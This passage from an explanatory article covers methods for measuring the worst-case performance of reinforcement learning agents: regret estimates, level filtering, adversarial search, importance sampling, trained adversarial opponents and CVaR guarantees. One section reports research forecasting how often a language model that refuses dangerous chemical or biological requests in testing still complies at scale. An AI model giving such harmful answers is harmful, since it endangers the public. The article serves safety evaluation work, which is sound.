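The difference between low return and high regret also affects training. When Dennis and colleagues trained an adversary to build mazes that minimise an agent's return, it was rewarded for making the goal unreachable. In a hopping task, a similar adversary pushed on the robot's joints, and at full strength it kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training. An adversary that maximised estimated regret had to leave the task possible. Agents trained against it solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against the return-minimising adversary.

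### Why regret is seldom computable

To calculate regret, a tester needs to know the best possible return in every variant. In a small grid maze, the tester can calculate it from the shortest path to the goal. No such calculation exists for a robot on generated terrain, so the tester would have to train a separate agent for each variant, and could not prove that any of these agents was the best possible. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls exact regret intractable in complex environments for this reason.

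Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the worst-10 mean of raw returns that Rigter and colleagues report. Agents C and D illustrate its weakness. In the Terrain Walker tasks, for example, WAKER-M's worst-10 mean is 955 for flipping and 313 for running, with an upper limit of 1,000 for both. Without knowing the best achievable returns, a reader cannot tell how much of the gap comes from weaker running policies and how much from the difficulty of running on rough ground.

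### Filtering out unsolvable variants

Evaluators can also remove the impossible variants before testing. *No Regrets* keeps only levels in which the goal is reachable. If an ideal agent could solve each remaining level every time, and success scores 1, regret equals the agent's failure rate.

In the same study, the researchers trained agents in single-agent JaxNav on the levels where they failed most often. When the researchers filtered out unsolvable levels, these agents performed about as well as agents trained with the study's own method, SFL. Without the filter, they performed poorly because this way of choosing levels favoured unsolvable ones.

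A reachable goal does not guarantee that success is possible. In the four-robot version of JaxNav, the check covers each robot's route separately, so it could accept a level in which two robots must pass each other in a corridor too narrow for both.

Rough terrain has no simple route to check, so Gilewicz and colleagues count a level as solvable if at least one trained policy succeeds there at least once. They select levels using one batch of four episodes per policy and compute scores on another, then swap the batches, so that the same lucky success can't both admit a level and raise the score on it.

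The result still depends on which policies take part. With 14 training methods and five seeds per method, each level receives 280 attempts per batch, so a level that every policy solves 1% of the time has a 94% chance of passing the filter. With a single method, the level would receive only 20 attempts and have an 18% chance. Adding methods to the comparison can therefore let harder levels through the filter and lower the scores of the existing methods.

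A better agent may be able to solve levels that current agents fail. At full difficulty, the best method solved 19% of levels on the Unitree Go1 robot and no more than 5% on the Go2, Barkour and Spot. The rest may be physically impossible or just too hard for these policies. On Go1 and Barkour, success rates at lower difficulties were still rising when training ended, so longer training might solve more levels.

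The filter is most misleading when it relies on the agent's own record. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to choose training levels. It treats a level as unsolvable if the agent has never solved it. In a small share of the paper's random mazes, a locked door blocks the only route to the goal, and the agent must fetch a key first. An agent that had never learned to use keys would fail all of these mazes. If the same rule were used in a test, it would remove them and could leave the agent with a perfect score.

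### Comparing with the best known agent

A tester can also replace the best possible return with the highest average return that any available agent achieves:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}}(\pi_i,\theta) = \max_j U(\pi_j,\theta) - U(\pi_i,\theta).$$

If the tester knows these averages accurately, the result is a lower bound on regret, because no agent can beat the best policy. The bound can be far below the true regret. For example, if every available agent fails in a solvable variant, the estimated regret there is zero.

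Chance can also make the regret estimate too high. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent as the reference and subtract the first agent's average return from the second agent's highest return over several runs. They found that this gave a less noisy training signal, but it is a risky way to measure regret. Suppose both agents average 700 in a variant, the best achievable average, and their returns across runs have a standard deviation of 60. The highest of ten returns will average about 792, so the estimated regret will average about 92 when the true regret is zero.

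The choice of reference agent also affects which variants have high estimated regret. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) found that the method of Dennis and colleagues, applied to a car-racing task, often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the reference agent. Such tracks have high estimated regret, while harder tracks on which both agents do badly have little or none.

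Some methods estimate the best possible return in a variant by taking the highest return observed in any run. *TRACED* (2025) describes one such score, Maximum Monte Carlo, which subtracts the agent's prediction of its future return from that highest return. Mead and colleagues point out that this score needs enough attempts for the best one to come close to the optimum, which is least likely in the hardest variants. *No Regrets* checked the score on 2,500 JaxNav levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. True regret in solvable levels falls as the success rate rises, but the score tended to rise slightly. The researchers suspect that the agent predicted its return poorly because it sees little of its surroundings.

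Mead and colleagues derive a lower bound on regret that needs no second agent. Let V(s) be the agent's expected future return from state *s*, and let $r_k$ be the reward at step *k*. In an environment without randomness,

$$\mathrm{Regret} \ge \max_t\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\Big) - V(s_0).$$

Suppose an agent entering a maze has a 50% chance of reaching a goal worth 1. It gets to a junction where its chance is 90%, then takes a wrong turn. Another policy could make the same moves up to the junction and have a 90% chance from there. Ignoring discounting, the best possible return is therefore at least 0.9, and the agent's regret is at least 0.4. In practice, a neural network has to estimate V, and if its estimates are too high, the calculation can give high regret even in an unsolvable maze. Mead and colleagues therefore combine a version of this estimate with their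 rule about levels the agent has never solved.

### Rescaling returns within each variant

Normalisation rescales each return so that a low reference value for that variant becomes 0 and a high one becomes 1. If the references are 0 and the best possible return, the earlier agent's 18 out of 20 becomes 0.9 and its 40 out of 100 becomes 0.4. When the best possible return is unknown, researchers often use the best and worst results in the study instead.

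When Gilewicz and colleagues combine results across robots, they rescale each robot's scores so that the worst training method gets 0 and the best gets 1. On their easier random levels, the methods' success rates range from 14.1% to 17.9% on Spot and from 20.9% to 60.1% on Barkour. One percentage point on Spot therefore counts about ten times as much as one on Barkour. Rescaling scores within each variant likewise magnifies differences between agents more when their scores are closer together.

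These scores also depend on which methods the study includes. On Go2, one method almost never succeeded (0.2%), so it set the zero point, and domain randomisation's 20.0% success rate becomes a normalised score of 0.58. Without the failed method, the zero point would rise to 10.0% and the score would drop to 0.41, although the agents' behaviour would be the same. Fixed reference points avoid this problem. For example, Agarwal and colleagues use an Atari scale based on random and human play.

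### When no agent can bring regret to zero

Even exact regret can include losses that the agent cannot avoid. The best policy for a variant is specific to that variant, so it can act on information that the agent doesn't have. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching it scores 1 and choosing the wrong side scores −1.

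The best policy for each maze scores 1. An agent that guesses at random averages 0, so its regret is 1 in each maze. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other. No agent can therefore keep its larger regret below 1.

Suppose the set of variants also includes ordinary mazes, where success scores 0.9 and failure scores 0. Two agents guess in the T-mazes, where their largest regret is 1. One solves every ordinary maze. The other fails all of them, but its regret there is at most 0.9. Both agents therefore have a largest regret of 1, and minimax regret ranks them equally.

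Beukman and colleagues show that training on the levels with the highest regret can stop an agent from learning. In one experiment, the agent must pull the correct lever out of 64. In some levels it can see which lever is correct, and in others it has to guess, with rewards and penalties ten times as large. When levels were chosen for high regret, the agent trained almost entirely on those where it had to guess. It did no better than chance on them, as expected, but it also failed when the correct lever was visible.

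The remedy, called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, works in rounds. The first round finds a minimax regret policy and the high-regret levels that an adversary would choose against it. The next round fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in those levels, then minimises the largest regret over the remaining levels. The rounds continue until they cover all levels. In the maze example, the agent would keep guessing in the T-mazes and learn to solve the ordinary ones, which it can tell apart from the T-mazes. Each round leaves regret unchanged in the levels already covered and cannot increase the largest regret in the rest.

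Beukman and colleagues tested an approximate version, ReMiDi. Agents trained with it learned to use the visible answers in the lever game and solved more ordinary mazes than agents trained with standard regret-based methods. The theoretical guarantees hold only if training reaches an equilibrium in every round, and the method requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels. The researchers designed their experiments to include regret that no agent could remove, and they note that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

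Including a T-maze in the test can give good and bad agents the same largest regret, much as including an unsolvable maze can give them the same minimum return. Reporting the largest regret separately for T-mazes and ordinary mazes would show the difference between the agents.

### Each agent's own worst variants or one common set

A tester can score each agent in the variants where it does worst, which shows how badly it can perform, or score all agents in the same set of hard variants. Two agents' worst variants may differ in difficulty, so a gap between their scores there does not necessarily reflect a gap in skill. In a common set, the best possible returns are the same for both agents, so the difference in their average returns equals the difference in their average regrets. The tester can therefore calculate the difference in regret without knowing the best possible returns.

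A common set of variants cannot show how bad an agent's worst cases are, because the agent may have other weaknesses outside it. The choice of set can also favour one agent. Suppose two agents each fail in ten of 100 solvable variants, with no overlap. Both score 0 in their own worst ten, but each scores perfectly in the other's, so using one agent's worst ten as the common set would favour the other agent. To be fair, the tester has to choose the set by a rule that does not depend on one agent's failures, such as selecting the steepest terrain before the test.

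Gilewicz and colleagues score each policy on the quarter of random levels where it does worst, using separate runs to select the levels and to score the policy. They also test all policies on a common set of stairs, trenches and other structured terrain that none of them trained on. On Barkour, a version of SFL succeeds in 19.4% of episodes on its worst levels, while a curriculum that adjusts the terrain to the robot's progress succeeds in 51.9% on its own worst levels. On the common terrain, SFL is slightly ahead, with 45.2% against 42.8%. That terrain was also unfamiliar to the policies, so the change in ranking does not come only from testing them all on the same variants.

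Comparing an agent's scores on its worst levels with its scores on other levels can also show whether the level matters. On W01-TEK, a robot built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, policies trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 84.5% of episodes on the easier random levels, 84.6% on their worst quarter and 87.3% on flat ground, so most of their failures had little to do with the terrain. On Go1, the corresponding figures were 34.9% on the easier levels, 27.4% on the worst quarter and 65.7% on flat ground, so terrain made a large difference. The levels were ranked using only four episodes each, and such a rough ranking tends to understate the gap between the worst quarter and the rest.

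With a common set, a tester can also compare two agents variant by variant, as in the heatmaps of *No Regrets*, but some differences will arise by chance. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore calculate the difference expected by chance and compare the observed differences with it. They pool 40 episodes per method on each level, so two identical methods that each succeed half the time will differ in observed success rate on a level by about 9 percentage points on average.

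To find out why an agent scores low in a variant, a tester can run other agents there. If one of them succeeds repeatedly, the variant is solvable. If they all fail, the tester can train a new agent on that variant alone. Success would show that a solution exists, though the new agent may have memorised something that a general agent cannot observe, such as which way to turn in a T-maze. If the new agent also fails, the question remains open, because longer training or a better method might still succeed.

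## What does deliberate search find that random testing misses?

Random testing finds variants where the agent does badly only as often as the test distribution produces them. Deliberate search uses information about the agent, such as its results in earlier episodes, to choose variants likely to make it do badly.

A random test and a search both produce a lowest return, but only the random test indicates how common such returns are. After 100 random episodes, about 1% of future returns will be lower than the lowest one observed. If a search finds a maze where the agent always fails, we still don't know how often the agent will encounter such mazes, if ever.

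### Grid search over physical parameters

When a variant depends on only one or two numbers, the tester can try evenly spaced values of each. Ten friction values and ten body masses give 100 combinations, and the worst case is the combination with the lowest average return. The result depends on the chosen ranges, not on how often each combination occurs in practice. This search fits the goal of robust reinforcement learning, which *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) defines as the best worst-case performance over a range of environments.

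Because of selection bias, the lowest average on a grid usually underestimates the agent's true average at that combination, so the tester should run the agent there again. A grid can also miss failures that lie between its points. If a robot falls only when friction is in an interval 0.02 wide, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has about a one in five chance of including a value in that interval. With many parameters, finer grids soon require too many tests. For a race track described by 12 numbers, trying ten values of each would mean testing a trillion tracks.

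### Mazes altered to make an agent fail

A maze has far too many possible wall layouts to cover with a grid of test cases. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for layouts in which trained agents do badly. The agents must find a goal in a three-dimensional maze, which they see from a first-person view. Agents of this kind had recently matched human performance, on average, on randomly generated mazes.

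According to *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019), the search used derivative-free optimisation to minimise the agent's expected reward. This kind of method needs only the agent's scores. It runs the agent in several layouts, uses the scores to choose new layouts, and repeats.

The search found mazes in which the agent failed nearly every time. Random sampling almost never produced mazes with a high failure probability, so even the worst-10 mean of an ordinary random test would probably not have included one.

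The agents kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls. Removing walls cannot block a route, so if the goal was reachable in the original maze, it was still reachable in the simpler one by a route at least as short. The low scores on these simple mazes reflect a weakness of the agents, not impossible mazes.

Ruderman and colleagues also found that mazes discovered by attacking one agent caused failures in other agents, including some with significantly different network architectures. This suggests a cause that the agents share, such as a gap in the mazes they trained on, rather than a quirk of one network.

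Other weaknesses are specific to one agent. *Learning to Design Games* (2017) describes a program that learns to build difficult mazes for a particular agent, on grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8. One agent used depth-first search, which follows each route to its end before backing up. The program gave this agent wide enclosed areas with a single entrance, where it had to visit every cell twice. The mazes for the other agents looked different.

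### Predicting failures from weaker versions of the agent

A search guided by scores needs some variants to score visibly worse than others. If each episode either succeeds or fails, and the agent almost always succeeds, nearly every variant gets the same score, so the scores can't guide the choice of what to test next. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, addressed this problem by using data from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often.

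They tested their method on two simulated tasks. In Humanoid, a human-shaped robot has to stay standing, and a variant is a starting pose. The robot fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The starting poses came from successful runs by a separately trained agent, which ensured that a good agent could avoid falling from each one. In Driving, a variant is a track shape described by 12 numbers, and the agent fails if it hits a wall.

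The median Humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after slightly fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. By the earlier formula for missed failures, even 300,000 random test episodes would have about a 7% chance of containing no falls. The search worked as follows:

1. During training, the researchers recorded the starting pose of each episode, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions, and whether it fell.
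2. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of a fall from the other three pieces of information. They left out the earliest part of training, when the agent fell very often.
3. They drew 10,000 starting poses at random from the test distribution and selected the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. They ran the agent once from that pose. If it stayed up, they returned to step 3 and drew 10,000 new poses.

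This saves time because the network can assess a pose much faster than the simulator can run an episode. The table shows median results for five agents on each task.

| | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, search | 33 | 5 |
| Time to first failure, random testing | 77 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Time to first failure, search | 6 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
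| Time to train the network | 70 minutes | 5 minutes |

On Humanoid, the search needed about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. It was 61 times faster when the time to train the network is included. These agents date from 2018, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current robots, but finding rare failures is still a problem.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which reran the agent in the variants where it had failed during training, starting with the most recent failures. On Humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall. One of the five agents no longer fell from any of the recorded poses, although it still fell from others. Testing an agent only on a fixed list of past failures can therefore make it look safer than it is, because it may have learned to handle those cases.

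### From selected failures to a failure rate

The search on Humanoid found a fall about once in 33 episodes, compared with once in 110,000 for random testing. The first figure is much higher because the search deliberately selects dangerous poses. Importance sampling corrects for this kind of selection by giving less weight to variants that the tester has oversampled. If *p*(θ) is the probability of variant θ under the test distribution and *q*(θ) is the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimated failure rate from *n* episodes is

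$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(\theta_t)}{q(\theta_t)}\,c_t ,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if episode *t* ends in failure and 0 otherwise. To see why this is correct on average, let f(θ) be the agent's failure probability in variant θ. The expected value of each term is

$$\sum_\theta q(\theta)\,\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,f(\theta) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,f(\theta),$$

which is the failure rate under the test distribution. The tester can choose any *q* that gives some chance of being drawn to every variant where the agent can fail.

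Suppose 1% of variants are icy, and an agent fails 10% of the time on ice and never elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, so a random test of 1,000 episodes would contain one failure on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. If a tester drew icy variants half the time, the same number of episodes would contain about 50 failures. Weighting each failure by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 corrects for the oversampling and gives an estimated overall failure rate of 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%.

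The method becomes unreliable if the tester misjudges which variants are likely to cause failures. In the same test, each dry variant has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single failure on dry ground would roughly triple the estimate. If the agent can fail on dry ground but doesn't during the test, the estimate will be too low.

The estimate varies least when *q*(θ) is proportional to *p*(θ)√f(θ). If two variants are equally common and an agent fails 1% of the time in one and 4% in the other, it should therefore run twice as often in the second. Uesato and colleagues did not know the true failure probabilities, so they used the network's predictions. They drew variants at random and kept each with probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. Errors in these predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, as long as no predicted risk is zero where the agent can fail.

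On Humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. On Driving, this method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. Estimating the Humanoid failure rate took about 450 times as many episodes as finding one fall, because a search can stop at the first weakness, while an accurate estimate has to cover all the common ways of failing.

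The method also helped choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of a Humanoid agent saved at different points in training. In 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 versions never fell, so random testing could not rank them. Importance sampling selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one expected from random testing. Choosing the final version would not have worked well, because reliability did not improve steadily during training. Measuring the failure rates of all 50 versions directly took 8 million episodes, or 231 days of processor time.

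### When weaker agents fail in different ways

The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, though the failure rates can be very different. If the final agent is 1,000 times less likely to fall from every pose, the most dangerous poses are still the same, and the search will select them. Multiplying every predicted risk by the same number also leaves the relative sampling probabilities in importance sampling unchanged.

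The assumption fails if the final agent has a weakness that earlier versions lacked. For example, a robot might learn late in training to recover from a stumble by taking a long step, and this step might make it fall when its feet start close together. Earlier versions did not take the step, so their data would not show that these starting poses are risky. The search would rarely select them, and the estimated failure rate would usually be too low.

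Uesato and colleagues reduce this risk in two ways. For Humanoid, their network compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones from training. If none is very similar, the predicted risk moves towards one half, so unfamiliar poses get more testing. They also suggest running a random test alongside importance sampling and using the random test's estimate if it finds several failures. Running both takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone. This safeguard would still miss a new weakness too rare for the random test to find.

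The results on the two tasks suggest the assumption held there. If the network had badly underestimated the risk of some common kind of failure, those failures would have had very large weights, and the estimates would have varied much more.

### Opponents trained against a frozen agent

In a competitive game, the opponent is part of the agent's environment. Training methods such as UACER and RACER train the agent and its adversary together. A tester can instead stop the agent from learning and train an opponent to beat it. Each version of the opponent is then a new environment variant, and training the opponent is a search for the variant in which the agent performs worst.

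*Adversarial Policies* (2020) applies this idea to games between simulated humanoid robots. The new opponents reliably beat the frozen agents, which had trained through self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against versions of itself or similar agents. In a penalty shoot-out described in MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack*, the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs, and the striker falls over without scoring.

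Training an opponent to beat one particular agent is often fairly easy, according to a 2020 interview with the researcher Adam Gleave about his experiments, on the podcast AXRP. *Adversarial Policies* explains that self-play exposes an agent only to a narrow range of similar opponents. More games against them would probably not have revealed the weakness that the trained opponent exploits.

An agent that performs well on average can still have weaknesses that random testing misses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and warns that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance.

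An adversary can also disturb what the agent observes, for example by adding small errors to its sensor readings. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that finding the strongest such attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and can be harder than the agent's original task. They also describe a walking robot that learned to hop on one leg while training against one kind of attacker. It did well under attack, but they suspect that it had partly adapted to that attacker. A fair test would therefore include attacks that the agent did not train against.

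### Why search effort changes the result

A search can show that an agent's worst case is at least as bad as the worst variant found, but not that nothing worse exists. If the search finds variant $\hat\theta$, then

$$\min_\theta U(\pi,\theta) \le U(\pi,\hat\theta),$$

where U(π, θ) is the agent's expected return in variant θ. The expected return in the worst variant found is an upper bound on the true worst-case expected return. The tester should estimate it from fresh runs, since a single low return may be bad luck.

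A harder search usually finds a worse result for the same agent. Uesato and colleagues varied the number of random poses from which the network selected the riskiest one. The table gives medians for the same five Humanoid agents, and the last column is the reciprocal of the number of episodes.

| Poses compared before each run | Episodes to first fall | Failure rate in selected poses |
|---|---|---|
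| 1,000 | 173 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 33 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 11 | 9% |

The agents did not change, but their failure rate in the selected poses rose from 0.6% to 9%. Search results for two agents are therefore comparable only if both searches used the same method and similar effort. A tester can plot the lowest average return found so far against the number of episodes used. If the curve is still falling when the episode budget runs out, the search has probably not found the worst case.

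A flat curve is weaker evidence, because the search may be stuck or in the wrong place. Kohli and colleagues describe many image classifiers that seemed robust against weak attacks but had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. They warn that testing with a weak adversary gives a false sense of security.

Search can miss failures, but formal verification can prove that a given range of inputs contains none. One technique, interval bound propagation, starts with a range of possible inputs to a neural network and calculates a range that must contain the outputs of each layer. If every output in the final range is acceptable, no input in the starting range can cause a failure. The calculated range may be wider than the true one, so the method can fail to prove that a safe network is safe. Kohli and colleagues report results for image classifiers, but an agent is harder to verify because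 each action changes what it observes next.

Liang and colleagues use a related calculation for agents with disturbed observations. At each step, they work out a set that includes every action an attacker could make the agent take, then assume the most harmful action in it. In theory, this gives a lower bound on the agent's return under attack, but the bound isn't guaranteed in practice because a neural network has to estimate the return.

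Some methods use search results to train the agent further. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) describes IWOCS, an algorithm that repeatedly looks for the worst environment dynamics and uses them to guide the search for a more robust policy. Evaluating the improved agent on the same variants would have the same problem as using a fixed list of past failures, so the final test needs a new search.

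### Forecasting rarer failures

Extreme value theory, the statistics of very high and very low values, can estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. It extrapolates from the riskiest variants in a random sample to riskier ones outside the sample.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to language models. A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries before users send it billions. Each query corresponds to an environment variant, and each further answer to the same query is a repeat. The model may refuse a dangerous request every time it is tested but still have a small probability of complying. This probability differs between queries, and the highest values indicate how quickly risk grows as users send more queries.

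Let $p_n$ be the failure probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*,

$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-b},$$

where *C* and *b* are positive constants. They estimate these constants from the ten riskiest queries in the test, then use the formula for larger values of *n*.

Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Let $p_n$ be the threshold that one query in *n* exceeds. As *n* rises from 100 to 1,000, $-\ln p_n$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in *n*, the threshold reaches 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore suggest how risky the worst of 100,000 will be.

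To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest probability of a specific harmful answer across 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries, instead of only the riskiest, was too low 72% of the time.

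The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Forecasts based on only ten queries depend heavily on which queries happen to be in the test.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once:

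$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.01% probability of failure, at least one failure is almost certain, but a search for the worst query would find none with a failure probability above 0.01%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also combines estimates for individual queries with extreme value theory. It calculates the probability that at least one of *n* future queries will have a failure probability above a chosen threshold τ:

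$$1-P(p_i \le \tau)^n .$$

If one query in 10,000 is above the threshold, there is a 63% chance that 10,000 queries will include at least one such query. Unlike the worst case found by a search, this probability depends on how often such queries occur.

Applying these forecasts to a robot would require many more episodes. A developer can calculate the probability that a language model gives a specific answer without generating it repeatedly, but has to estimate a robot's failure probability on a given terrain from repeated episodes. If that probability is 0.1%, 100 repeats will usually show no failures. Jones and colleagues faced a similar problem when they counted any answer that contained useful instructions as a failure. They sampled 100 answers to each query, and 500 for some substances. They suggest reducing the number of samples by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among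 the riskiest, or by using importance sampling.

The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the pattern among the riskiest test queries continues beyond the test set. Suppose a maze agent fails only when a corridor forms a spiral, and none of the test mazes contains one. Extrapolating from its failure probabilities in those mazes would not reveal the problem. A search over wall layouts might find the spiral, but it could also find a layout so unusual that the agent would never meet it in use. Jones and colleagues suggest weighing forecasts and searches against each other when deciding whether to deploy a system, because the two methods rely on different assumptions.

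## What does a good worst-case score say about conditions that were not tested?

A deployed agent rarely encounters the test variants in the same proportions as in the test. A delivery robot may spend a wet winter mostly on slippery ground, and it may also encounter ground unlike any in its test. If only the proportions change, the mean return on the worst tenth of test variants is a lower bound on the agent's average return. This guarantee doesn't extend to new variants, and experiments show that scores within the tested range only partly predict performance outside it.

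### The worst tenth as a guarantee

CVaR at level 0.1 is the agent's lowest possible average return if no variant is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test. At level α, a variant can be up to 1/α times as common. This is the dual form of CVaR. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as the expected value under a worst-case perturbed distribution.

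The proof is short for *m* equally likely variants. Let $u_i$ be the agent's average return in variant *i*, and let $p_i$ be the share of deployment episodes that take place there. Each variant's share of the test was 1/m, so its share of deployment can be at most 1/(αm). The lowest possible average return is

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i u_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le p_i\le \frac{1}{\alpha m},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i = 1 .$$

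Suppose a deployment distribution gives some share to variant *j*, while variant *i*, where the agent does worse, is still below its limit. Moving a share δ from *j* to *i* changes the average by δ(u_i − u_j), which is negative. The average is therefore lowest when the worst variants have the largest share allowed. If k = αm is a whole number, the *k* worst variants take up the whole deployment with a share of 1/k each, and the average return is

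$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{(i)} ,$$

which is the worst-k mean of the variants' average returns. If αm is not a whole number, the next-worst variant gets the share that is left over. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) gives the same recipe for the losses of a classifier: sort them from worst to best and assign each the maximum weight until none remains.

For example, suppose we treat the 100 episodes of agents A and B from the first section as 100 variants with fixed returns. B returns 0 in one variant and 95 in the other 99. If the bad variant becomes ten times as common, it makes up 10% of deployment, and B's average return falls to 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. A returns 50 in ten variants and 100 in the rest. If each of those ten becomes ten times as common, they make up the whole deployment, and A's average return falls to 50.

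| Largest increase in any variant's share | Lowest average return, A | Lowest average return, B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 95 | 94.05 |
| 2 times | 90 | 93.1 |
| 10 times | 50 | 85.5 |
| 50 times | 50 | 47.5 |
| 100 times | 50 | 0 |

The overall means in the first row apply only if the proportions stay the same, while the minimums in the last row hold for any mixture of the tested variants. B has the better guarantee if the largest increase is between about 1.2 and 47 times; otherwise A does. The choice of *k* therefore sets how large a change in proportions the score covers.

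Variants can easily become more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test. Suppose a test draws friction uniformly between 0.2 and 1.0. A robot that works only on surfaces between 0.2 and 0.28 meets those values exactly ten times as often as in the test. If there are four parameters and each is confined to half its range, the remaining variants become 16 times as common. The steep ground that Rigter and colleagues used in their re-weighting schedule made up about 2% of the test distribution, so a robot that walked only there would meet it about 45 times as often. A robot that spends years in one warehouse meets a single variant, and only the minimum score covers that case.

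The guarantee can also cover bad luck within a variant. For the earlier agent with a mean of 700, the worst tenth of variants averages 559.6 and the worst tenth of episodes averages 524.5. If only the proportions of variants change, and no variant becomes more than ten times as common, the agent's average return cannot fall below 559.6. If bad luck also becomes more common, the average can fall to 524.5 but no lower, as long as no possible course of an episode becomes more than ten times as likely.

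*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses this second reading to explain why training for a high CVaR can protect an agent against errors in its simulator. The agent maximises its return against an adversary that distorts the probabilities of whole trajectories (complete sequences of states, actions and rewards). The limit on this distortion applies to the whole trajectory, so small changes at every step can together exceed it. Suppose a robot slips with probability 1% at each of 100 steps, and worn feet raise this to 2%. A trajectory with five slips becomes 2⁵ × (0.98/0.99)⁹⁵, or about 12, times as likely. The guarantee from the worst tenth allows at most a tenfold increase, so it no longer applies.

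### Where the guarantee stops

Even if a tail score gives some conditions ten times their usual weight, it gives no weight to conditions that had no chance of being tested. Rigter and colleagues drew only length scales of 0.2 or more in their main test, so no tail score from that test limits how badly an agent can do on terrain with a length scale of 0.15.

If a share ε of deployment takes place in new variants, and the rest still respects the tenfold limit, the guarantee drops to

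$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} + \varepsilon\,a ,$$

where *a* is the lowest possible return. With 5% new variants and a = 0, B's guarantee falls from 85.5 to 81.2. If returns have no lower limit, there is no guarantee at all.

The guarantee also applies only to the true CVaR, which a test can only estimate. As the earlier calculation showed, a 100-episode test of B can easily contain no failures. The worst-10 mean is then 95, but B's average return could be 9.5 points lower than that after a tenfold increase in failures. A tester who wants a guarantee with a stated confidence needs a lower bound on CVaR, such as the one given earlier. This sampling problem does not arise if the deployment uses only the tested variants and the tester knows the agent's average return in each.

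### Steeper ground than any in training

Only experiments provide evidence about variants outside the test range. Rigter and colleagues tested their walking robots on two kinds of terrain outside the training range. One had stairs. The other had a length scale of 0.15, a quarter shorter than the shortest in training, which makes the peaks sharper.

Within the training range, the agents trained only on the hardest terrain had the lowest worst-10 mean of all the Plan2Explore methods on every walking-robot task except flipping. On walking, they scored 543, compared with 749 for domain randomisation and 818 for WAKER-M, which favours variants where the world model's estimated error is largest. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

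| Training method | Worst-10 mean, training range | Overall mean, training range | Overall mean, steeper terrain | Overall mean, stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAKER-M | 756 | 821 | 660 | 666 |
| Domain randomisation | 726 | 821 | 603 | 623 |
| Re-weighting | 737 | 797 | 674 | 684 |
| Hardest terrain only | 595 | 680 | 665 | 642 |

On steeper terrain, the hardest-terrain agents scored 665, level with WAKER-M and 62 points above domain randomisation. Based on the worst-10 means alone, one would have expected them to come last.

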